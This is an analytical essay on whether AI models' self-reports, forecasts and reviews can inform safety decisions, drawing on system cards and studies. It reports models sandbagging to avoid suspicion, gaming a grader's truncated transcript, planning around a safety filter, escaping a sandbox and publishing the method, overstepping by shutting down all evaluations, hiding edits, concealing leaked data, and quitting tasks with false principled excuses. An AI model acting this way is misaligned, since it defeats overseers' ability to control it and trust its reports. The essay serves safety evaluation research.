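In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 hospital cases. Each system read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. It could answer yes, no, that the record lacked the necessary data, or that the case was medically ambiguous. The table pools the results of all 16 systems on half of the cases.

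| System's answer | Average stated confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% | 3.8 points |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% | 23.4 points |
| Lack of data | 83.9% | 54.4% | 29.5 points |
| Medically ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% | 46.1 points |

Accuracy fell by 52 points from the first row to the last, while stated confidence fell by less than 10. With this table, a reader can treat 80% confidence in an "ambiguous" answer as about a one-in-three chance that the answer is correct, but reviewers have no such table for a statement like "I am 80% confident that this model is safe to release".

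Confidence figures can be too high and still be useful if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. To measure this, researchers estimate how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Figures assigned at random would give 50%. The 16 systems scored between 56% and 71%, and the more accurate systems did not score higher.

This ordering affects how much human work a system needs. In Chatrath and colleagues' procedure, a clinician reviews every answer with a confidence below a threshold. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy in the final answers, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 147 of the 375 cases (39.2%), while Sonnet 5 needed 111 reviewed (29.6%).

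Overconfidence alone doesn't necessarily increase the number of reviews. If a system's confidence figures were all 10 points too high, its users could raise the threshold by 10 points and the clinician would see the same cases. The number rises when wrong answers get higher figures than right ones, or when a system uses so few different figures that no threshold works well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different figures and met the target only if the clinician reviewed every case.

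The uneven overconfidence in the table probably makes the ordering worse, though Chatrath and colleagues do not measure by how much. They also tried a rule that sends every "lack of data" or "ambiguous" answer to the clinician, whatever its confidence. Across all the targets they tried, the clinician reviewed 48.9% of cases on average under this rule, compared with 53.0% when the rule used confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste effort. Knowing which kinds of answer a model tends to get wrong may therefore be at least as useful as knowing its confidence.

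All these review figures assume that the clinician is right 90% of the time. If that falls to 80%, the average share of cases that need review rises from 53% to 76%. The figures also count a correct answer as a success even if the system reached it improperly, and 22% of the audits contained a serious fault in the procedure. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those audits as failures, the average share needing review rose to about 70%.

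Models can also express doubt by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on short factual questions. One answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by the share of right answers would put the first model slightly ahead, although the second was right about 46% of the time when it answered, compared with 24% for the first. A developer that selects models by such rankings will tend to get models that guess, and a guess about a risk may look the same as a considered judgement.

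### Forecasts of their own behaviour

Reviewers often want to know what a model would do in untested situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined whether a model's own forecast helps. They measured how nine models behaved on nine public tests, which covered faults such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and cheating to get a high score. They ran the three frontier models both with and without written reasoning.

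Each test covered a range of situations. In one, a model answered exam questions on different subjects, and a user then pushed back against its correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar recorded how often the model gave in on each subject and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means the two followed the same pattern perfectly and 0 means no relation.

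| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, model asked about AI in general | 0.16 |
| Model's own past results, read by the model | 0.19 |
| Model's own past results, read by another model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about AI in general | 0.28 |
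| Exact test questions, other models asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. When models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general picture of AI assistants, which models probably learned from text about AI. The best forecast in the table is based on tests of other models and uses no answers from the model being forecast.

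On some tests, the models behaved nearly alike, so it is unsurprising that they failed to predict what was distinctive about their own behavior. But on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and the models still failed to predict it. Behavior on these tests is also harder to forecast because the model saw only the opening of what could become a long interaction.

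Reviewers usually have test results for earlier models already, so a model's self-forecast is useful only if it adds to them. Blandfort and Pawar measured how closely self-forecasts correlated with a model's behaviour after accounting for other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.04 for forecasts from a description, which could be chance, and 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20) for forecasts from the exact questions. The latter is a small but real contribution, explaining a little over 1% of the variation that other models' behaviour leaves unexplained. A reviewer who gives such a forecast almost no weight is therefore about right.

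The forecasts were also biased in the model's favour. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise against treating a model's "I would not" as reassurance. If a developer can't test the behaviour directly, it can test a similar model, or show the model the exact situation and ask what AI agents in general would do.

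Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at forecasting their own behaviour. The difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is possible. The experiment also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that knows and misreports it.

Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on its own past behaviour, which improved the models' forecasts only for the same kind of behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the models had behaved before it. A reviewer who relies on such a forecast would have to test the model again after the training, and the new results might make the forecast unnecessary.

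### Introspection

Other experiments have found that models know something about themselves. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself better. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this suggests that the first model had access to information that its behaviour alone does not contain. The survey also describes work by Song and colleagues, however, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

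Critics of the first result argue that models predict any similar model well, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and that this comes from access to their own learned concepts, but argues that these experiments don't show models observing their own processing.

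Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of question asked. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model predicts the first, second or third word of its own answer to a question. In another, it predicts the probabilities it will assign to two options after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. Each answer depends on a single prompt, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network may already represent it while reading that prompt. But a single pass through the network does not represent how often the model would lie across a thousand different conversations. Most questions about deployment risk concern behavior across many conversations, so success on single-prompt questions is weak evidence that a model can answer them accurately.

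Lindsey tested introspection more directly with a method called concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, add it to the network while the model is running, and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know what they added, so they can count correct reports and false alarms. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports in its overview of this research that large models notice some injected concepts. That gives some reason to ask models about their internal states. But an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and models might not notice a tendency built in by training in the same way.

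### Training models to admit faults

A model has a simpler task when it describes something it has just done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking that could produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty.

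If a model in training cheats on a task and says so, it usually earns a lower score, which trains it either to hide its cheating or not to cheat. OpenAI scored the model's confession separately from its main answer, and only for honesty, so an admission could not lower the answer's score, and an accurate one raised the confession's score. In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those numbers although the counts were wrong, then admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

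OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of answers. That percentage is of all answers, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it confessed depends on how often it broke instructions. It confessed about 91% of violations if it broke instructions in half of its answers, but only 56% if it broke them in a tenth.

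The post gives no overall false alarm rate either. Suppose 5% of answers break an instruction and the model confesses to 90% of those. If it also wrongly confesses after 5% of sound answers, 49% of its confessions are correct, but if that rate is 30%, only 14% are.

OpenAI also tested the effect of poor scoring by training a model with a weak judge, which the model could fool in both its main answers and its confessions. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is easier to produce than a consistent false one.

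Almost all of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about honesty, but it limits what a reviewer can learn from the absence of a confession, because even an honest model will not report a fault it cannot recognise. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on a fairly small scale. The tests also covered only single answers, so a model that reliably admits to a miscounted sentence may still be unable to judge whether it is safe to leave running for a week.

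Models also sometimes report finishing work they never did. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which models were asked to run code, read a file or query a database but had no tools to do so. Earlier Claude models often invented the tool's output. Mythos Preview did this least, and usually pointed out that the tool was missing. A reviewer who reads "I searched all the logs and found nothing" should still check the activity records for the search.

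### What the reasoning text leaves out

Models' reasoning text often fails to reveal faults that their final answers leave out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put a hint about the correct answer in the prompt. Models used the hint but acknowledged it in only a minority of their reasoning texts. When Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers and asked for explanations, the models generally gave plausible reasons and did not mention the bias.

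Such gaps may arise because a model hides information in its wording, for instance by using a numbered list for one meaning and a bulleted list for another. Anthropic tested for this using 9,000 mathematical solutions from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase by a different model, which would have removed most hidden signals. The two copies did about equally well on mathematics problems, so the original wording probably contained little hidden information useful for the task.

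This result rules out a secret code, at least in mathematics, but Anthropic notes that a model without one may still leave out information that a monitor would need. The test also measures only whether hidden content helps the model solve mathematics problems, so it would miss content that doesn't help, such as the model's knowledge that it is breaking a rule.

Anthropic gave several models a password, told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, and had an AI investigator try to extract it in 50 separate attempts per model. None of the models reliably kept the password secret over long conversations. Persistent questioning may therefore reveal more than a single request for a self-assessment, although a password is a specific fact that the model was told to hide.

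### What measurements inside the network add

Anthropic also looked at the activations of early versions of Mythos Preview while the models misbehaved. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the activations into patterns called features. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly, then give it a label such as "security bypass".

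In one case, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, and then planned a way around it. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active as it wrote the plan, although the plan mentioned none of these. A reviewer who read only the text would have seen the model accept a correction and propose an alternative. The filter blocked the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a harmless script.

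In another case, the model lacked a credential it needed for a task and searched for one in places where it should not have looked. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active throughout. When early versions broke rules or crossed boundaries, Anthropic often found features that indicated some awareness of this.

The significance of such awareness is less clear. Anthropic's second tool, the activation verbaliser, describes activations in ordinary language. In the case of the blocked setting, its descriptions suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. The features are consistent with this reading, since they would be active if the network represented that it was getting around a check, whether or not it also represented this as wrong. In the case of the credential, neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong. A reviewer who sees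 "policy violation" on a chart could easily mistake it for proof of bad intent.

In one training task, a fault left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid and fairly innocent solution, but a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding the behavior could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones.

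The features do not predict behaviour in a simple way either. When Anthropic artificially strengthened features for rule-breaking, the model became more likely to take destructive actions in some situations and less likely in others, where the stronger features seemed to draw its attention to the problem and make it stop. The same reading can therefore appear whether a model is about to break a rule or refuse to.

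Anthropic made the verbaliser by training an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe activations, so its descriptions are close to a self-assessment. They can include invented details, and Anthropic relies on them mainly when the same concept appears repeatedly. The sparse autoencoder covers only one layer of the network, in one saved copy of the model, so it may miss what the network represents elsewhere.

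Anthropic used features to search many training transcripts for problems, so the published examples are highly selected. The system flagged a transcript if a feature was more active in it than in 99% of a comparison set. Each feature would therefore flag about 1% of transcripts similar to the comparison set, even if nothing was wrong with them. A Claude-based system sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. Staff then read the most worrying groups.

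That process is a good way to find cases worth reading, and those cases show that the text can omit something important. They can't be used to calculate the share of faults the process catches, because nobody knows how many faults produced no unusual activity in the chosen features. To measure that share, researchers would need models with planted faults, as in the auditing games.

### When a model recognises a test

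Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make both behavioural tests and self-assessments misleading, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safe in its test record. For example, if a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2%.

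Sometimes the recognition appears in the reasoning text. In one research task, Mythos Preview improperly obtained the correct answers and used them to prepare several results of different quality. Its reasoning text included the point that a perfect score might look suspicious to a human reviewer, and it submitted a less accurate result. The text also described the task as a capability evaluation and suggested that this might make its behaviour permissible. A reviewer could learn all of this from the reasoning text, but much less from the score.

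A model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic therefore looks for this recognition in the model's activations, and also inhibits the features that represent it to see how the model behaves without them. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour in the original test may have depended on recognising the test. But researchers can suppress only the representations they have found, so an unchanged result is weaker evidence than a changed one.

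Evaluation awareness also complicates research on self-forecasts. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, some frontier models almost never misbehaved in the tests of agents. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that these models may have been safe or may have recognised the tests. If a model behaved well because it recognised the tests, a prediction that it would misbehave would have looked wrong in the study but might have been right about ordinary use.

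A model could also escape detection by misbehaving so rarely that a test of ordinary size would miss it. To test whether models can deliberately act this rarely, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action in 1% of cases. In 4,000 attempts without help, Mythos Preview never took the action, and neither did two earlier models. When the instructions suggested a way to generate random choices, Mythos Preview took it 18 times, or 0.45% of the time. These results suggest that deliberately rare misbehaviour was difficult for these models unless they were given a method.

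### Favouritism towards related models

Developers often ask one model to judge transcripts from another, so they need to know whether a model is more lenient towards related models. Anthropic tested this by having Claude models score transcripts for safety on a ten-point scale. Some of the transcripts contained unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. The instructions attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's frontier model, although a small Claude model had produced them all. Anthropic measured favouritism as the difference between the average scores under the two labels.

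Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured transcripts with the Claude label. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was below 0.1 points and could have been due to chance.

A model can show low favouritism and still score inaccurately. One that gave 9 out of 10 to every transcript would show no favouritism but would miss every unacceptable action. The test compares scores under two labels, so any error that a model makes equally under both cancels out, including errors from blind spots that related models share.

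The test also used a small model's transcripts so that the judges would not recognise their own work. This isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't show how a judge responds to reasoning that closely resembles its own. In an evaluation described in the same system card, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 score how well Mythos Preview followed the company's written principles. Anthropic warns that a model may score well simply because it reasons like its judge.

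Judging a transcript is also easier than judging a risk, because the transcript contains the action and the judge only has to recognise it. An estimate of what a new model will do in deployment is closer to the forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar tested, where naming the model itself shifted the answer by 15% of the scale. In Anthropic's grading test, the Claude label shifted the score from the early Mythos Preview by less than 1% of the scale. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the small shift in grading is not a reason for a reviewer to trust a model's risk estimates.

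To search for sandbagging, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher checked the 20 that it scored as most suspicious. One contained behaviour related to sandbagging, in which Mythos Preview submitted a less accurate result to avoid suspicion. Several others contained cheating or refusals, so the flags were useful. But the researcher checked only flagged transcripts, so we don't know what share of the sandbagging Sonnet caught. If someone had read a random 300 of the other 980 and found no sandbagging, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained any.

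## What developers' published reports show about the use of model assessments

Anthropic has published reviews in which one Claude model examines the company's draft report on another. In the best-documented case, Anthropic agreed with the reviewer that it should ideally have better measurements of one kind of misbehaviour, but didn't say whether the review changed the report, the tests or the release. Two other decisions, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, were based on tests and the models' behaviour.

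These documents show what staff asked the model, what it could read, what it answered and how the company replied. They don't show how much weight staff gave the model's view, because they don't include staff's risk estimates from before and after reading it.

### Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.8 report

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. A long section covers alignment, including whether the model has hidden goals, misleads users or undermines safeguards. Staff asked an instance of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, to review a near-final draft of this section. Anthropic describes the review as an experimental source of additional assurance.

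Mythos Preview could also read many of the company's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of staff discussion of the assessment, and it could assign parts of the work to other agents. Staff asked it to compare the draft with these discussions and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out a serious concern. They weren't interested in typos or minor mistakes. They also asked for a short summary for publication, without commercial secrets, details that might help someone misuse the model, or claims the company couldn't support.

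In its summary, Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and candid, and reported no false statements or signs of omissions in bad faith. It noted that the draft prominently discussed the problem that had worried staff most, the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders (the programs or models that score its answers). It then named three weaknesses.

The draft concluded that the speculation about graders had not affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model does whatever it expects training to reward, even if this isn't what the user wants.

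Anthropic found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong. In one case during internal use, a grader kept prompting the model to continue because tests were failing. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, so Opus 4.8 stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that range.

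Opus 4.8 behaved better overall than earlier models in training and tests, which gave Anthropic some evidence for its conclusion. But a model that is good at working out what a grader rewards might also do well in tests, so good results are weak evidence against training-gaming unless a test can distinguish training-gaming from real good behavior.

Another weakness concerned tasks that Opus 4.8 stopped early, presenting this as a principled limit. According to the review, there was evidence from inside the network that the model knew it was taking a shortcut. The draft covered users' feedback and this internal evidence in separate sections, and Mythos Preview recommended connecting them. A reader who saw only the feedback might think the model was too cautious and not suspect it of avoiding work and giving a false reason.

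Finally, Mythos Preview recommended that the authors confirm a claim about transcripts from late in training by making sure someone had checked the version Anthropic was about to release, across all the relevant kinds of training task. A model changes during training, so a finding about one saved copy may not hold for the next.

In a two-line reply, Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of the model's tendency to game its training. The reply did not discuss early stopping or the claim about late training.

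### What the review changed

The section on the review doesn't state whether staff rewrote the draft, ran another test or reconsidered the release. Elsewhere in the card, the published summary of Anthropic's main findings still concludes that the speculation "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", and doesn't mention that a test for training-gaming was missing. The section on pilot use lists early stopping among users' complaints but doesn't refer to the evidence from inside the network. This doesn't settle whether staff acted on the review, because they may have dealt with these points elsewhere or toned down a draft that was originally stronger.

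The timing limited what the review could achieve. Staff can add a caveat to a near-final draft in a few minutes, but a reliable test for training-gaming might take weeks to develop. If the same comment had come at the start of testing, it could have influenced which tests staff ran.

Anthropic's agreement that a test was missing isn't evidence that Mythos Preview influenced the company either. The model was reading staff discussions, so staff may have already known about the gap. If so, the model's comment made the gap public without changing anyone's opinion inside the company.

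The favourable verdict is hard to use unless reviewers know how often Mythos Preview approves a draft that has a serious omission. Suppose 10% of drafts have one, and the model approves 60% of those and 90% of the rest. Its approval then lowers the chance of a serious omission only from 10% to about 7%. Anyone with a full list of the evaluations can check the remark about training-gaming without knowing these rates.

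### Candour and danger

Staff asked Mythos Preview whether the draft matched their internal discussions, which is a question about whether the draft was candid. If staff had raised a fault in Slack and left it out of the draft, the model could have found it. But if everyone had overlooked the fault, it would have appeared in neither place, and the model could have correctly said that the draft reflected what staff believed.

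A reviewer who reads "broadly accurate" as a second opinion that Opus 4.8 is safe would therefore be giving weight to a judgement that nobody asked Mythos Preview to make. The comment on training-gaming went somewhat further by questioning whether the evidence supported a conclusion, but the published review contains no estimate of the risk.

A check on candour is still useful because most outsiders can't do one themselves. A reader of a system card can't tell what staff discussed and left out, so Milgrom's argument about disclosure doesn't apply. A model with access to those discussions can look for missing concerns, but the reader has to trust that the company gave it access to the relevant channels and would have published an unfavourable answer. Anthropic told Mythos Preview that it would like to publish the model's view, but that isn't a commitment to publish whatever the model writes.

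### The reviews of Opus 4.7 and later models

Mythos Preview had reviewed the alignment section for Claude Opus 4.7 six weeks earlier. The commentary *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes from that review, in which the model called the section a fair summary but said some of its opening points were milder than the detailed findings or the language researchers had used while working. The review also disclosed that the authors had worked under significant time pressure, would have liked longer to resolve some open questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. It advised readers to consider these limits when weighing the conclusions.

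The main open question was about evaluation awareness. When researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested, the model became more deceptive, and the effect was slightly larger than in previous models. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes Anthropic as calling the results moderately concerning because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on conditions that resemble a test. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Anthropic broadly agreed with Mythos Preview's review. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the day it published the system card.

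| | Review of Opus 4.7 | Review of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |
| What it could see | Near-final draft and related Slack discussions | Near-final draft and many Slack channels |
| Overall verdict | Fair summary | Broadly accurate and candid |
| What it flagged | Mild wording in the opening points, time pressure, open questions about evaluation awareness, limited internal use | No test for training-gaming, early stopping not connected to internal evidence, a late-training claim to confirm |
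| Anthropic's published response | Broad agreement | Called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be ideal |

The comment about time pressure is an example of what reviewers can learn from access to internal discussions. A test result looks the same whether the team had a day or a month to check it. If the team was short of time, a reader should be less confident in all its conclusions, including those the review didn't question.

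Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, when writing its review of Opus 4.8, came across information about its earlier review in Slack and tended to write a very similar one instead of working from scratch. Staff then told it to avoid discussions of previous reviews and identified places where it might run into them. If they had not noticed the problem, readers would have seen two matching verdicts and might have taken the second as independent support for the quality of Anthropic's reports.

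Staff also ran the review more than once in this episode. They had a good reason to reject a copied review, and they disclosed it. But a developer that doesn't publish the number of attempts could repeat a review until it gets a favourable one.

Telling a model not to look at earlier reviews may not be enough to stop it. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes tests on its internal infrastructure in which models could come across data they had been told not to use. All the Claude models it tested occasionally concealed that they had seen such data, and they were less likely to admit using it when the instructions described its use as cheating. Mythos 5 was much more likely than earlier models to volunteer that it had seen leaked information, though its overall rate of dishonesty was similar. Staff could block the reviewing model's access to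 earlier reviews, or check the activity logs for which messages it had opened.

Anthropic has continued the practice. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, also contains a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Mythos 5's review of the August Risk Report followed two months later.

When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, the model repeatedly asked staff to verify its answers against evidence from its internal states. The tests of models' self-reports support that advice. The request is also a self-report, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 has unusual insight into its own limits, but staff can follow it without trusting the model.

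### Reviewers from the same model family

Models from one company tend to make similar mistakes, so a Claude model reviewing a report on Claude may miss the same faults as the Claude models that gathered the evidence. Anthropic used Claude models at several stages of the Opus 4.8 assessment. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts from training and rated how concerning they were. In the main behavioural audit, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual restrictions each tested Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios.

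Mythos Preview helped produce the evidence and then reviewed the draft report on it. If the model had failed to recognise a kind of deception during the audit, it would probably not have noticed that this kind was missing from the draft.

Anthropic checked whether the choice of investigator affected its comparisons between models. The two investigators generally agreed, and switching between them never turned a significant result in one model's favour into a significant result against it. This is good evidence that the comparisons didn't depend on the quirks of a single investigator. The check can't reliably detect blind spots that the investigators share, because those would make them agree.

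Mythos Preview was also less reliable than Opus 4.8 at reporting honestly on its own coding work. In one evaluation, it reported dishonestly about five times as often. This shows that a more capable model isn't always more honest, but it doesn't show that the review was inaccurate, because reviewing a document is a different task.

The criticism applies less to a review that draws on human discussion. If a researcher wrote in Slack that a result looked suspicious, Mythos Preview's review could include this even if no Claude model would have noticed the problem. People can also check the specific gaps it listed. A general reassurance, such as that the draft omits nothing important, is riskier because readers can't easily check it and a shared blind spot would make it wrong.

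A model from another developer would probably share fewer assumptions, although in the forecasting study of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, errors were also highly correlated between models from different companies. That model would need access to Anthropic's internal discussions to make the same comparison, and Anthropic might not want a competitor's product to read them. Human reviewers inside Anthropic have that access, but they may share assumptions with the colleagues who wrote the draft.

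*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* credits Anthropic for printing the model's criticisms, but raises the related concern that readers tend to accept results from a standard method that they would question from an experimental one. It notes that methods for examining activations, which Anthropic presented as new in the card for Mythos Preview, had become standard procedure nine days later.

Repeated use doesn't make a method less accurate. It could build the track record that these reviews lack, but only if someone returned to each review after the model had been in use for some months and recorded which concerns were justified and which problems the reviewer missed. Without that follow-up, repeated favourable reviews would mainly lead people to see the next one as normal.

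### Human reviews of the 2025 sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR and a team inside Anthropic reviewed the report and saw unpublished evidence. They endorsed the company's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted parts of the supporting argument.

These reviewers gave their own opinion of the risk, which staff did not ask Mythos Preview to do. Their answer was also more informative than a simple approval. Someone can accept that a risk is low for reasons other than the report's, and a reader who knows this will be more careful about applying the report's argument to the next model.

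Developers do reuse such arguments. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reasons that the new model is less capable than Mythos Preview and has no worrying change in alignment, so it doesn't raise the risk from misaligned models above the level assessed for Mythos Preview. This shortcut is sensible if the earlier assessment was sound, but any error in it carries over to Opus 4.8, and a review that only compares the new draft with current discussions may miss it.

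METR depends on developers for access but does not answer to Anthropic, so its endorsement is more independent than one from an Anthropic employee or a Claude model. Its review of the August 2026 Risk Report likewise accepted the level of risk but disputed part of the analysis.

In all of these cases, the reviewer, whether a person or a model, supported the report's main message and criticised the details. Good reviewers would do this if the reports were sound, but so would reviewers who were reluctant to reject a report, and a handful of approvals isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

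### The 24-hour check before internal use

Before Mythos Preview became a reviewer, Anthropic had to decide whether its own staff could safely use it. Anthropic had usually allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested a version was ready. This model was so much more capable that Anthropic held it back for 24 hours, because a misaligned model with access to the company's systems could have damaged them.

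During that time, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

- ran an enlarged version of the automated behavioural audit, and a variant that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested;
- replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents;
- checked for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities;
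- tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

Staff combined the findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed. The assessments Anthropic lists include many uses of models as tools but no request for a model's opinion on whether to go ahead.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. It was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. The team recommended internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

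The worst behaviour appeared later. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite a specific warning to be careful. The model also published internal technical material against a user's wishes, and in one case it hid unauthorised edits from a file's change history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. The company acknowledges that it was unaware of this level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

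A short check was unlikely to catch early versions of the model trying to conceal a rule violation, which happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, staff would need to review about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Reviewing 2,300 sessions, the number in Anthropic's later audit of the model, would give about a 2% chance. The real chance may have been higher because audits use scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, the automated investigator had trouble imitating very long sessions, where staff were most worried about the model's behaviour.

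In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that it had not tested those long sessions enough. The 24-hour limit had encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures, and restricting access to a few people had reduced the variety of situations. The company still considered the check worthwhile and planned to repeat it for future models and to rehearse it on earlier versions.

A model that had objected to the lack of long tests would have been right that the testing was inadequate and that long tests were worth running. But the objection might not have helped much, because staff already considered long sessions the greatest concern and lacked the time and tools to test them properly. The same may be true of training-gaming in Opus 4.8. If reviewers already know about a gap, how much weight they give a model's warning matters less than whether they can delay the decision until someone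 fills the gap.

Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general release because tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. The company instead offered the model to a small number of partners for defensive work, though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes part of its assessment to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

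### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model did not stay within the scope of its task and authorisation reliably enough and fell short in how it reported its work to users.

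OpenAI therefore counted the model's poor reports about its own work as a fault. Using self-reports this way differs from asking a model whether it is safe. Suppose activity logs show that a model exceeded its authority in 10 of 100 tasks, but it told the user about only four. The six omissions show a problem with its honesty or self-knowledge, and reviewers can establish this without trusting the model's statements. They also learn to give little weight to its statement that it stayed within bounds.

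Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which here means giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and a developer that looked only at completed tasks might have preferred it for this reason. But the same persistence can lead a model to work around a restriction. Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem and stopped too early.

CBS News reports no test scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was from an acceptable result. The decision came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and, according to the company, accessed public information on US government websites. Those incidents may have made OpenAI's leaders less willing to accept a borderline result. Even so, OpenAI's stated reasons were about what the model did and how it later described its actions, not its assessment of its own risk.

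### Staff concerns about unreleased models

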